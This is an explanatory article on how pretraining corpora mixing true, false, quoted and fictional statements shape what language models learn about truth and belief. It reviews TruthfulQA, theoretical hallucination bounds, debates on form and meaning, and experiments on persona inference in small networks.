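# How the mix of description, deception, speculation and quotation in training text shapes what language models learn about truth and belief

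## What training text contains and what predicting it requires

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. Much of what they can do comes from pretraining, a first phase in which the network is trained on trillions of words, largely from the web. People wrote those words to inform, sell things, mislead, guess, quote others or tell stories, and almost none of the true sentences are labelled as true. The resulting models still answer many factual questions correctly, but they also get some wrong in recognisably human ways. Researchers want to know how the same text produces both results, and whether a model represents the world, only the opinions of the people who wrote the text, or something cruder than either.

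### Next-token prediction

Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then compares this forecast with the token that the author actually wrote. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token:

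loss = −log p(actual next token | context)

The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly changes the network's weights, its billions of adjustable numbers, in the direction that would have lowered the average penalty.

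The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that in a certain kind of passage, 97 authors in 100 continue "the Earth is" with "round" and 3 with "flat". The best prediction then gives "round" a probability of 0.97 and "flat" 0.03. A model that gave "round" all the probability would have a high loss on the other three passages. The loss depends on what authors wrote, so the shape of the Earth affects it only by influencing what they wrote.

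Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if continuing a quiz. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, typically by training it on sample answers and rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Post-training can also train the model directly to answer truthfully, so the effects of the pretraining text are easiest to see in base models.

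### One sentence, six uses

The sentence "The Earth is flat" can turn up in a corpus as at least six different things.

| Use | Where it might stand | What the writer believes | What tends to come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | A post on a flat-Earth forum | It is flat | Arguments about the horizon, distrust of NASA photographs |
| Lie | A poster by a promoter who sells tickets to flat-Earth conventions | It is round | Much the same arguments, then a price |
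| Speculation | "Suppose the Earth is flat" in a physics lesson | Usually that it is round | Consequences, often an absurd one |
| Quotation | A reporter's interview with a believer | Unstated | The believer's name, then somebody else's view |
| Fiction | A priest's speech in a fantasy novel | It is round, though not in the story | A voyage to the edge |
| Refutation | An article on popular myths | It is round | Eclipses, time zones |

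The writer both asserts the sentence and believes it only in the first row. The forum post and the promoter's poster are hard to tell apart because they can match word for word. Other text by the same people would distinguish them, such as the promoter's email to a travel agent about a round-the-world ticket.

How often sentences describe, deceive, speculate or quote depends on the register, a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses an English web corpus whose registers include wikis and information sites (about 695 billion tokens), advertising, opinion, discussion forums and song lyrics (about 20 billion). Register helps identify how a sentence is being used but doesn't determine it, since news reports quote liars and opinion blogs contain many facts.

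### What a model could learn from it

A model could learn which words tend to appear together, such as that "flat" is fairly likely to follow "the Earth is" and often appears near "horizon" and "hoax". It could learn what particular speakers believe, which helps to predict a forum member's next post. Or it could learn the shape of the Earth, which helps to predict even passages that don't mention it, such as flight schedules, eclipse tables and complaints from Sydney about a phone call at three in the morning. The Earth's shape affects the events these writers describe, whatever they believe about it.

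Learning any of this lowers the loss, and a model's output is often not enough to tell which of it the model has learned. If a model continues a flat-Earth leaflet with another flat-Earth claim, it may be using only word statistics, or it may represent the leaflet's author as mistaken and predict what that author would write next. Researchers therefore also study the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes for every token at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read some property from these activations.

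In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) gave questions to Alpaca, an early post-trained model, and trained probes to predict whether its answers would be truthful, using only its activations on the question before it began to answer. The best layer gave an F1 score (a measure that balances misses against false alarms) of about 65%, which is above chance but far from reliable. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts truthfulness, but not whether the model uses that information, or whether the probe is detecting truth or something correlated with it. Joshi and colleagues suspect that this probe picked up on style, or on false presuppositions in the questions.

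### The source as a hidden variable

One model has to predict both the forum post and the encyclopedia article, and the text often does not state outright which it is. The source of a passage, meaning the author, speaker or institution behind it, is a latent variable: something not written in the text that would help to predict it. Joshi and colleagues, who call sources "agents", model the corpus as the output of many of them, each with its own beliefs and style. Probability theory then gives the best forecast as a weighted average over sources *s*:

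p(next | context) = Σₛ p(s | context) · p(next | s, context)

The first factor is the probability that source *s* wrote the passage so far, and the second is the probability that *s* would continue it this way.

Suppose there are just two sources. The reliable one writes 90% of documents and answers a typical question correctly with probability 0.95. The unreliable one writes the other 10% and answers correctly with probability 0.3. Before a document gives anything away, the chance that its next answer is correct is

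0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885.

Now a falsehood appears in the document. The reliable source writes this particular falsehood with probability 0.02, the unreliable one with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is reliable falls from 0.9 to

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.018 / 0.078 ≈ 0.23,

and the chance of a correct next answer becomes

0.23 × 0.95 + 0.77 × 0.3 ≈ 0.45.

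A second falsehood with the same probabilities would leave the reliable source at about 1% and the chance of a correct answer near 0.31.

A base model can encode the right answer to a question and still put more than half its probability on wrong ones if the preceding text looks like the work of someone who would get the question wrong. A false answer from a base model is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than the same answer from a person trying to be helpful.

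The formula is an identity that holds for any way of dividing the corpus into sources, so it does not show that real networks represent sources. Experiments are needed to test whether they do, because a network could arrive at the same 0.45 by learning that falsehoods tend to follow falsehoods, without representing any source.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

When enough people repeat a false claim, the weighted average can favour it even in an ordinary context. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, named the resulting errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have high likelihood on the model's training distribution. Their test, which made these errors a research subject, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and proverbs. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you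 will have seven years of bad luck. Slogans can have the same effect. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example that models often answer "Gillette" when asked which company makes the objectively best razor, probably because of the advertising in their training text.

Lin and colleagues chose questions to be hard for GPT-3. They tested candidates on its largest version and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model. Their scoring applies a strict standard of truth but counts non-answers such as "No comment" as truthful. The best-performing model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's.

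The result that drew the most attention was that larger models did worse. In the GPT-3 family, under the default prompt, the share of true answers fell from 37% for the smallest model to 20% for the largest. This is what one would expect if a better imitator of web text also imitates its errors better. But the questions could also have confused large models with odd wording, or suited GPT-3's particular weaknesses. To check the wording, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these controls in every family. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. On the second possibility, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's model Gopher, noted that the pattern also appeared in other model families, which had not been used to choose the questions.

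Small models were often truthful because their answers contained so little information. The largest GPT-3 gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative than the smallest (18% against 14%), and the largest model also beat the smallest on this measure in the three other families. Larger models did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, which leaves less room for empty answers, but no model there did significantly better than guessing. The results therefore support reasonably well the finding that scale made models more prone to repeat myths, but not the idea that it made them worse at giving useful true answers.

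The trend has not lasted. In a later revision of their paper, Lin and colleagues reported that the largest Gopher, Anthropic and InstructGPT models (the last a post-trained GPT-3) were improving with size again, though very slowly. Linear extrapolation gave an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters a score of only 48%, but they expected real models to do better. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found similar reversals elsewhere. Of eleven other tasks on which larger models had done worse, only four still showed the decline when models of up to 540 billion parameters were included. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) still listed TruthfulQA as a case of "Unwanted Imitation", based on the original experiments. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the benchmark's creators reported that the decline no longer held even for base models, though they were unsure what rigorous testing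 would show for the original free-answer version. Post-trained models scored well above base models of similar general ability.

Post-training explains that gap but not the recovery of base models. In terms of the mixture formula, larger base models may have become better at recognising when a careful source would be answering. Nobody has shown this from TruthfulQA scores, and leaked test questions could also explain some of the improvement; *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence of such contamination. More pretraining does not help steadily, either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contains obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and the model must then judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. During pretraining, models went back and forth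 between tracking what is true and what merely sounds true.

Current scores are hard to determine. In 2025 the test's makers introduced a version in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, was probably close to human level on this version. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) also describes contemporary models as approaching the human baseline, but it shows that much of the test can be passed without knowing anything. A simple classifier that uses six surface features of an answer, such as its length and its number of negations, and never receives the question, sorts true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 of the true answers and in none of the false ones. The paper also cites a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answer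 choices alone.

Surface cues do not fully explain TruthfulQA scores. Namjoo and colleagues removed most of these cues to produce a subset of 476 questions, which ranks 14 openly available models in nearly the same order as the full set (a rank correlation of 0.915). Few scores are available for the newest models. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but far fewer do so on responsible AI benchmarks. In May 2026, the top entry on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard, at 66.9%, was a model with only 8 billion parameters, presumably because the makers of larger models had not submitted scores. TruthfulQA is probably now more useful as a definition with 817 examples than as a way to compare leading models.

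### Imitative falsehood and hallucination

Some of a model's false statements repeat myths from its training text, while others, called hallucinations, do not appear in that text. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a multiplication problem. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812, but the product is 152,643. GPT-3 gave the wrong figure because it had not learned to multiply reliably, not because the figure is a common belief. An invented birthday for an obscure chemist is the same kind of error. Joshi and colleagues also make this distinction and study only falsehoods that the pretraining data support.

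The difference affects how to fix the error. A closer fit to the corpus should reduce mistakes like the multiplication, but it can make a myth more likely where the myth outnumbers its refutations. Success with myths is also weak evidence of good factual recall. The best models had come close to human level on the two-choice TruthfulQA well before December 2025. That month, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro, then its leading model, scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, which tests whether a model can recall short facts without looking them up. Better training has raised such scores, but a mathematical lower bound on hallucination applies even to a base model whose probabilities match its training text well.

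## Theory: what a perfect predictor of text would learn

### Errors from error-free text

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved the first version of this bound. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Both papers assume that every statement in the training text is true, which favours the model.

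A model that matched the distribution of such text exactly would make no errors, because the text contains no false statements. But matching it exactly would require an impractical amount of text. Real models generalise from a sample, and the proof shows a limit on how well they can do so.

The proof turns writing into sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half picked at random from the set E of plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and call it an error otherwise. Let err_sort be the share that this method gets wrong, and err the share of false statements when the model writes freely. Then

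err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model's own output lands among the statements it rates above 1/|E| with how often real text does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, for example, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so sorting true dates from false ones is close to guesswork. But texts about such people do state dates, so a calibrated model also states dates, and nearly all of its dates are wrong.

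To estimate how common such people are, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. They call this share the singleton rate, sr. For facts that follow no pattern, with N training examples, they prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

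where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose that a corpus has 100 million birthday statements and that 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. For a perfectly calibrated model the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18% wrong answers.

Cleaning the text can't lower this figure, because the calculation already assumes perfectly clean text. Cleaning can remove imitative falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues treat separately as "garbage in, garbage out" and expect to push real error rates above the bound. A careless filter could even make hallucination worse. If it discards an unreliable local-history page that held the second mention of someone's birthday, that birthday becomes a singleton.

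The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every system. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is a badly calibrated model of human text. Post-training can make a model more like this program. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks reward guessing instead, since nine of the ten popular ones they reviewed give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

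### Inferring the author from the text

In a corpus of true statements no two authors contradict each other. Real authors do, and Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, asks what good prediction requires in that case. He borrows the belief-desire-intention model from the philosophy of action and describes the writing of a corpus in three steps:

1. The population supplies an author with beliefs B and desires D, with probability p(B, D).
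2. The author forms an intention I to communicate something, with probability p(I | B, D).
3. The author turns the intention into an utterance U, with probability p(U | I).

The model trains only on the utterances. Its target is the total probability of each utterance over all the hidden states that could have produced it:

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) · p(I | B, D) · p(U | I), summed over B, D and I.

This is the earlier mixture over sources, with each source split into what it believes, what it wants and what it means to say. The split helps with deception because the flat-Earth promoter and the forum member differ in beliefs and desires even when they write the same words.

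Andreas gives the example of a text that sets out to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. The next words depend on what else a person with this unusual belief is likely to believe, and knowing grammar and botany helps little in predicting them. A model that can infer the writer's likely other beliefs from the first few words will therefore predict better than one that can't. The same reasoning applies to desires and intentions.

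From this he argues that existing models sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of authors and characters, and that these representations then affect what the models write. One of his examples is a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a small network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activation of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that neuron at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match.

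He also reinterprets the TruthfulQA results. GPT-3 scored 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained the answers to the test questions, so the model must have had some information about which answers a careful person would give.

On this account, it may make no sense to ask whether a base model believes that the Earth is round. Andreas argues that if a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition, and that only the individual authors it models in a given context have beliefs. He illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia whose contributors disagree. The model narrows the range of likely authors with each word it samples, rather than choosing one at the start, so one unlucky early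 word can make it write the rest of the text as a crank would.

A network might still learn a shared representation of the world. Most authors agree about most things, so it might save capacity by storing their shared beliefs once and each group's differences separately. The argument does not show whether networks do this.

The argument also shows only that a predictor has an incentive to learn hidden variables such as an author's beliefs, not that it will learn them. Andreas notes that learning hidden variables without labels is hard and often ends with wrong values, and that some text has no communicative intention behind it. One of his samples begins with a writer who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. A version of GPT-3 continued the sentence with the explanation that she had always made it for them as a child, which no author with coherent beliefs would write.

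### The dispute over form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between forms and the communicative intents people use them to convey. These intents concern something outside language, and understanding means recovering them from the form. A corpus contains only forms, so in their view it lacks the signal needed to learn the relation.

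In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. Small talk goes well, because a plausible reply is enough. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send back the kind of praise that followed similar messages. When she is running from a bear and needs a weapon made of sticks, it can't offer anything useful. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

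A second thought experiment replaces English with the programming language Java. A model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and must then run a program. Bender and Koller consider the task plainly unfair because the training data doesn't include what the code does, and they use the task to make that point.

One reply to this example is that real code contains unit tests, short checks in which programmers state what a piece of code should return, so a collection of code contains some information about what programs do. Bender and Koller accept this only for a learner whose developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests.

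A more general reply is that people tend not to contradict themselves or state what they have already implied, so a model needs some grasp of what sentences mean to predict which ones occur together. Someone who has written "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. Julian Michael, whose essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) reviews the dispute, is among those who have made this argument, and the idea goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954.

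Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If meaning is a link to things outside language, a system that has never had contact with those things lacks it, however well it writes. Bender and Koller also predicted that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They thought no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", but models trained on text have since learned such sums. Their distinction between intent and fact is still useful. As they point out, speakers can be mistaken or deliberately misleading, so even a perfect reading of intent would not by itself reveal what is true.

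### When assertions are enough

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the unit-test reply into a mathematical question. Their hypothetical learner can query an oracle that answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more than any corpus could provide. After a finite number of queries, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, without access to the oracle, must then be able to tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context where both are valid.

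This is always possible in a strongly transparent language, where an expression has the same value wherever it appears. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is 8 in every context. The proof constructs the representation by listing all possible strings in a fixed order, finding the first one that the oracle declares equal to the target expression, and using its position in the list. Two expressions have the same value exactly when they get the same number.

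The guarantee fails without transparency. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of tiny Python programs that check whether a number n is smaller than a hidden constant M, which may be infinite. The learner must work out when this check is equivalent to "True". If M is infinite, every query returns "equal", but the learner must stop after finitely many queries, and these can't rule out every finite M. For example, if the largest n it tried was 1,000, a language with M = 1,001 would have given the same answers, even though the two languages differ for every n above 1,000.

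The result applies only to a learner that must perform perfectly in every context, whereas a language model just needs to do well on text that people write. If n has a known upper limit, a simple search finds everything the learner needs with few queries. Some non-transparent languages are also learnable. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code, but they don't prove it.

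Belief reports are the standard example of opacity in natural language. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero". Superman is Clark Kent, but if Lois doesn't know this, swapping the names can make a true sentence false. "Believes" is a non-factive verb, which reports a belief without implying that it is true. The paper proves that a language with such contexts can't be strongly transparent, provided that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. If both names contributed the same value everywhere, swapping them could never change whether the sentence was true.

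They then tested the effect of transparency on real networks. They generated 819 million training sequences in a small logical language built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". Each sequence equated two formulas with the same value. In a second version of the language, certain negations reversed the meaning of "true" or "false" elsewhere in the formula, so the value of a symbol depended on its context. They trained one network to predict the next symbol, like GPT-2, and another, modelled on RoBERTa, to fill in hidden symbols using the text on both sides. The table gives their accuracy on unseen formulas, where 50% is chance.

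| Test | Transparent language | Context-dependent language |
|---|---|---|
| Next-symbol network, simple probe for whether two formulas are equal | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Next-symbol network, completing a formula with its value | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Fill-in network, completing a formula with its value | 95.4% | 50.4% |

The 91.1% is an average over five question formats whose results varied widely. Still, the next-symbol network learned much of the opaque language, so opacity made learning harder but didn't prevent it. When Wu and colleagues left out training sequences that equated a formula with itself, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. People seldom write statements like "corgis are corgis", so a natural corpus may contain few of them.

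For English, Wu and colleagues used pairs such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". One can be true and the other false if she doesn't know that Gagarin went to space. That can't happen with "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos". A probe on the largest GPT-2 and on BERT, an early model trained to fill in missing words, sorted simple pairs perfectly, but it could have done so by spotting the verb. When every sentence contained both kinds of verb, accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT. This is weak evidence about larger models, because the probe received only a summary of each sentence and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Such models also seemed able to learn the distinction when trained further on labelled examples.

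### Reading entailment from probabilities

The reply about cats also has a mathematical version. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions about writers, entailment can be calculated from the probabilities of texts alone.

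The analysis starts with an unrealistically simple writer, who picks each sentence at random from all the sentences they believe. In a corpus by such writers, x entails y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as "x x". If x entails y, anyone who believes x also believes y, so after writing x they are as likely to write y as to repeat x.

Their more realistic writer follows the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, weighing the information in a sentence against the cost of saying it. After x, a writer with beliefs w says y with probability proportional to

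exp(α · information that y adds after x − cost of y)

where α sets how much information matters. If x entails y, then y adds nothing, and only its cost counts. Write $ for the end of the text. The theorem is that x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The left side compares saying y after x with stopping after x. The right side makes the same comparison after y itself, where repeating y is certain to be redundant.

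Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat". Suppose writers add a redundant sentence of this length once for every 20 times they stop. Both ratios are then 0.05, and the test correctly indicates entailment. Now let y be "One is orange", and suppose writers repeat it at the same rate, so the ratio on the right is still 0.05. After "I have two cats", this sentence gives new information, so writers might add it twice as often as they stop, which makes the ratio on the left 2. The ratios differ, so x does not entail y. The difference between their logarithms gives a score, which is 0 in the first case and ln 2 − ln 0.05 ≈ 3.7 in the second.

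This theorem requires writers to be sincere, but they don't have to be correct. Flat-Earthers who avoid contradicting themselves provide evidence about which sentences imply which others, just as astronomers do. Consistent liars would too, since their text matches that of someone who believes it. An ideal model could therefore learn from a corpus of errors what the sentences in it imply without learning which of them are true.

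The test has several limitations. According to a later erratum, rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass it. Testing ten-word sentences by counting them in a corpus would take about 10¹⁷ training sentences, some ten million times GPT-3's training data. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences it wasn't trained on, but the formula needs the probability of saying the same thing twice, and training does little to make that estimate accurate. Merrill and colleagues recovered entailment from simple models trained on text from artificial writers, but doubted that the method would work with neural models of the time.

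*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the entailment score on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs. The score separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than chance, and on the broad collections it worked better for models that predicted text better. But entailed sentences scored higher than the rest, whereas the theory predicted lower scores. The predicted direction held mainly for pairs that depended on words such as "and" and "or", or on numbers.

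The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, Wikipedia, reviews and question-and-answer pages for sentences that followed from the five before them. The share ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one news collection. They estimated that writers who avoided redundancy would produce at most about 0.001%. About 44% of the cases were repetitions, such as a restaurant reviewer repeating that the fruit in the beer was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as the last step of an argument about which family an extinct reptile belonged to.

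The test also came out reversed in a version that allowed for writers repeating themselves in case readers weren't paying attention. Merrill and colleagues favour a different explanation, which is that writers often give reasons and then state the conclusion, even though it follows, because it is easy to take in by then. They haven't shown that this accounts for the exceptions, and they acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could also have reversed the score. Shared vocabulary may also contribute, since an entailed sentence often reuses words from the first, and Bender and Koller cite evidence that BERT did well on one of the same collections by relying on word overlap. The experiment shows that the probabilities contain information about entailment, but it doesn't show that models obtain it in the way the theorem describes.

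### When an internal state counts as a belief

A model could represent what sentences imply, and what their authors think, without believing anything itself. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For a state that supposedly stands for the truth of a claim, they amount roughly to this:

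- **Accuracy:** it usually separates true claims from false ones on subjects the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** it treats related claims consistently, so that a high value for "the Earth is round" goes with a low one for "the Earth is flat".
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- **Use:** the model's output depends on it.

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on experiments to argue that no single criterion is enough. The probe that predicted Alpaca's truthfulness gives modest evidence of accuracy, but no evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. The model does use the review neuron, but that neuron tracks a writer's attitude to a product. A model trained on mixed text may also have a state that tracks what the current author believes. This state will look accurate in encyclopedia articles, where authors are mostly right,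 so researchers also have to test it on text whose authors are wrong to distinguish it from a state that tracks the world.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single number from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that more capable models are generally more predictable. These findings need not contradict Andreas, whose argument concerns a model of many authors. Post-training rewards a model for answering as one assistant, which could give it a stable set of opinions that the base model lacked. His claim about the base model is easiest to check with a corpus in which the experimenter has chosen each author's beliefs.

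## Small models trained on text by invented authors who disagree

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas built a small corpus of this kind about an invented world, which is described by a list of propositions such as "cats are mammals". A-type and B-type authors believe different sets of these propositions. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including propositions that contradict each other. Each type writes roughly a third of the articles. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions that the author believes.

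Andreas generated 10,000 articles and used them to train an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. The network received no information about who wrote each article.

The trained network then produced its own articles. An A-type author could have written 31% of them and a B-type author 33%, while only an O-type author could have written the other 36%. The articles contradict one another, but the network reproduced the corpus's division into authors. If it had learned only how common each proposition was, it would have mixed the two sets in almost every article. When the sets are equal in size and don't overlap, ten independent draws all come from the same set in only one of every 512 articles on average.

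A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author type of 98% of new articles. If each proposition is a single token, this is about the best possible accuracy. An O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five propositions from the same set, which makes the article look like A-type or B-type work at that point. Since a third of the articles are O-type, even a perfect reader would misclassify about 2% of all articles.

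Andreas also tested whether the hidden state affects what the network writes. He averaged the hidden states from A-type articles and started the network from that average. It then produced A-type propositions in 89% of samples and O-type propositions in the rest.

Andreas acknowledges that real authors don't recite random lists of facts. They write to achieve something, and their beliefs are too complicated to list. Nothing in his encyclopedia makes A-type authors right and B-type authors wrong, either, so a network can learn which type of author is writing but not which type to trust. Real text might be more informative if the authors who get things right resemble one another.

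### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues proposed that they do. No source is right about everything. A public health agency may be reliable on vaccines and have nothing to say about astrology. To separate truth from falsehood in general, a model would have to connect sources that are reliable on different subjects. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it can do so because these sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call such a cluster of sources a persona. It adds a level to the earlier mixture formula, with a persona π producing sources and each source *s* producing text:

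p(text) = Σ p(π) · p(s | π) · p(text | s), summed over π and s.

The extra level lets a model predict what a source will say about a subject the source has never discussed. A source that is careful about vaccines probably belongs to the truthful cluster, so it will probably be careful about blood types and personality too.

Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that language models infer from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful persona is writing, represent this in their activations and continue the text accordingly. They also hypothesize that models can do this only if the truthful sources in their training text have features in common. Testing this second claim requires control over the corpus, so they used arithmetic.

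### Arithmetic with true and false readings

Researchers trained small four-layer transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots, from scratch on equations. Each equation began with a token that named its source. Every operator had two readings, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. If the true reading of an operator is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful source writes that 3 op 2 is 5 and an untruthful one writes that it is 1.

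Most of the actual operators were stranger. For one of them, 37 op 58 is 36 on the true reading, which takes the first digit of 37 followed by the last digit of 58 + 58. On the false reading it is 100, which comes from adding the first digit of 58 to the first two digits of 37 + 58. No source was perfectly consistent. A truthful source used the true reading of an operator with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and an untruthful source used it with a probability between 0 and 0.2.

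One experiment used four sources and between 8 and 20 operators. In the version with a truthful persona, two sources were truthful on every operator and the other two on none. In the version without one, each source was truthful on its own separate set of operators, so no source was reliable in general. The researchers trained a probe on half of the operators to predict, from the activations at the equals sign, whether the network's answer would be truthful, and tested it on the other half. Whatever the number of operators, the probe did better when the corpus contained a truthful persona. Its results also varied less between runs.

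This is weaker support than it seems, because the same four sources appeared in the training and test halves. A probe could do well by detecting which source's token began the equation and learning that two of the sources are truthful. This shortcut fails in the version without a persona, because a source's truthfulness on some operators doesn't predict its truthfulness on the others. The difference between the versions could therefore arise even if the network had never grouped the truthful sources together.

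A better test required the network to extend a source's behaviour to an operator it had never seen that source use. Here there were seven sources and four operators:

| Source | With a truthful persona | Without one | Operators seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Truthful on all four | Each truthful on two | All four |
| C | Untruthful on all four | Truthful on two | All four |
| D | Untruthful on three | Same | First three |
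| E and F | Mixed | Same | First three |
| G | Truthful on three | Same | First three |

The researchers then measured how much probability the network gave to the true answer when D, E, F or G used the fourth operator. They repeated the experiment ten times with different operator definitions. G's record matches those of A and B, so an ideal predictor that had learned the clusters would give the true answer a probability of about 0.9.

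When the corpus contained a truthful persona, the network extended G's truthfulness to the fourth operator, and D's untruthfulness as well. Its predictions for E and F varied much more between runs. Without a persona, the predictions showed no clear pattern, and the network tended to give false answers even for G. Joshi and colleagues attribute the false answers for G to A, because A used the false reading of the fourth operator and was the source most similar to G.

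This supports the claim that a network needs truthful sources to behave alike before it can generalise from them. But the network learned which sources behave alike, and "true" is only the researchers' label for some of them. If the researchers had swapped the labels on every operator, the training text would have been identical, and they would have described the same network as generalising G's untruthfulness. In ordinary text, facts also leave traces that don't depend on who is writing, as the Earth's shape does in flight schedules. The arithmetic corpus has nothing comparable, so it can't show whether a model would use such traces.

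### Two answers in one network

Joshi and colleagues also examined whether the network first infers the persona and then works out only that persona's answer, or works out both answers and then picks one. They trained one probe to recover the true answer from the last layer and another to recover the false one, and tested both on the fourth operator. To check that the probes weren't doing the arithmetic themselves, they trained control probes to recover the answer for an unrelated operator.

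| Source | True answer | Control | False answer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (untruthful) | 92.7% | 47.8% | 96.4% | 24.6% |
| E | 91.9% | 45.4% | 94.7% | 25.0% |
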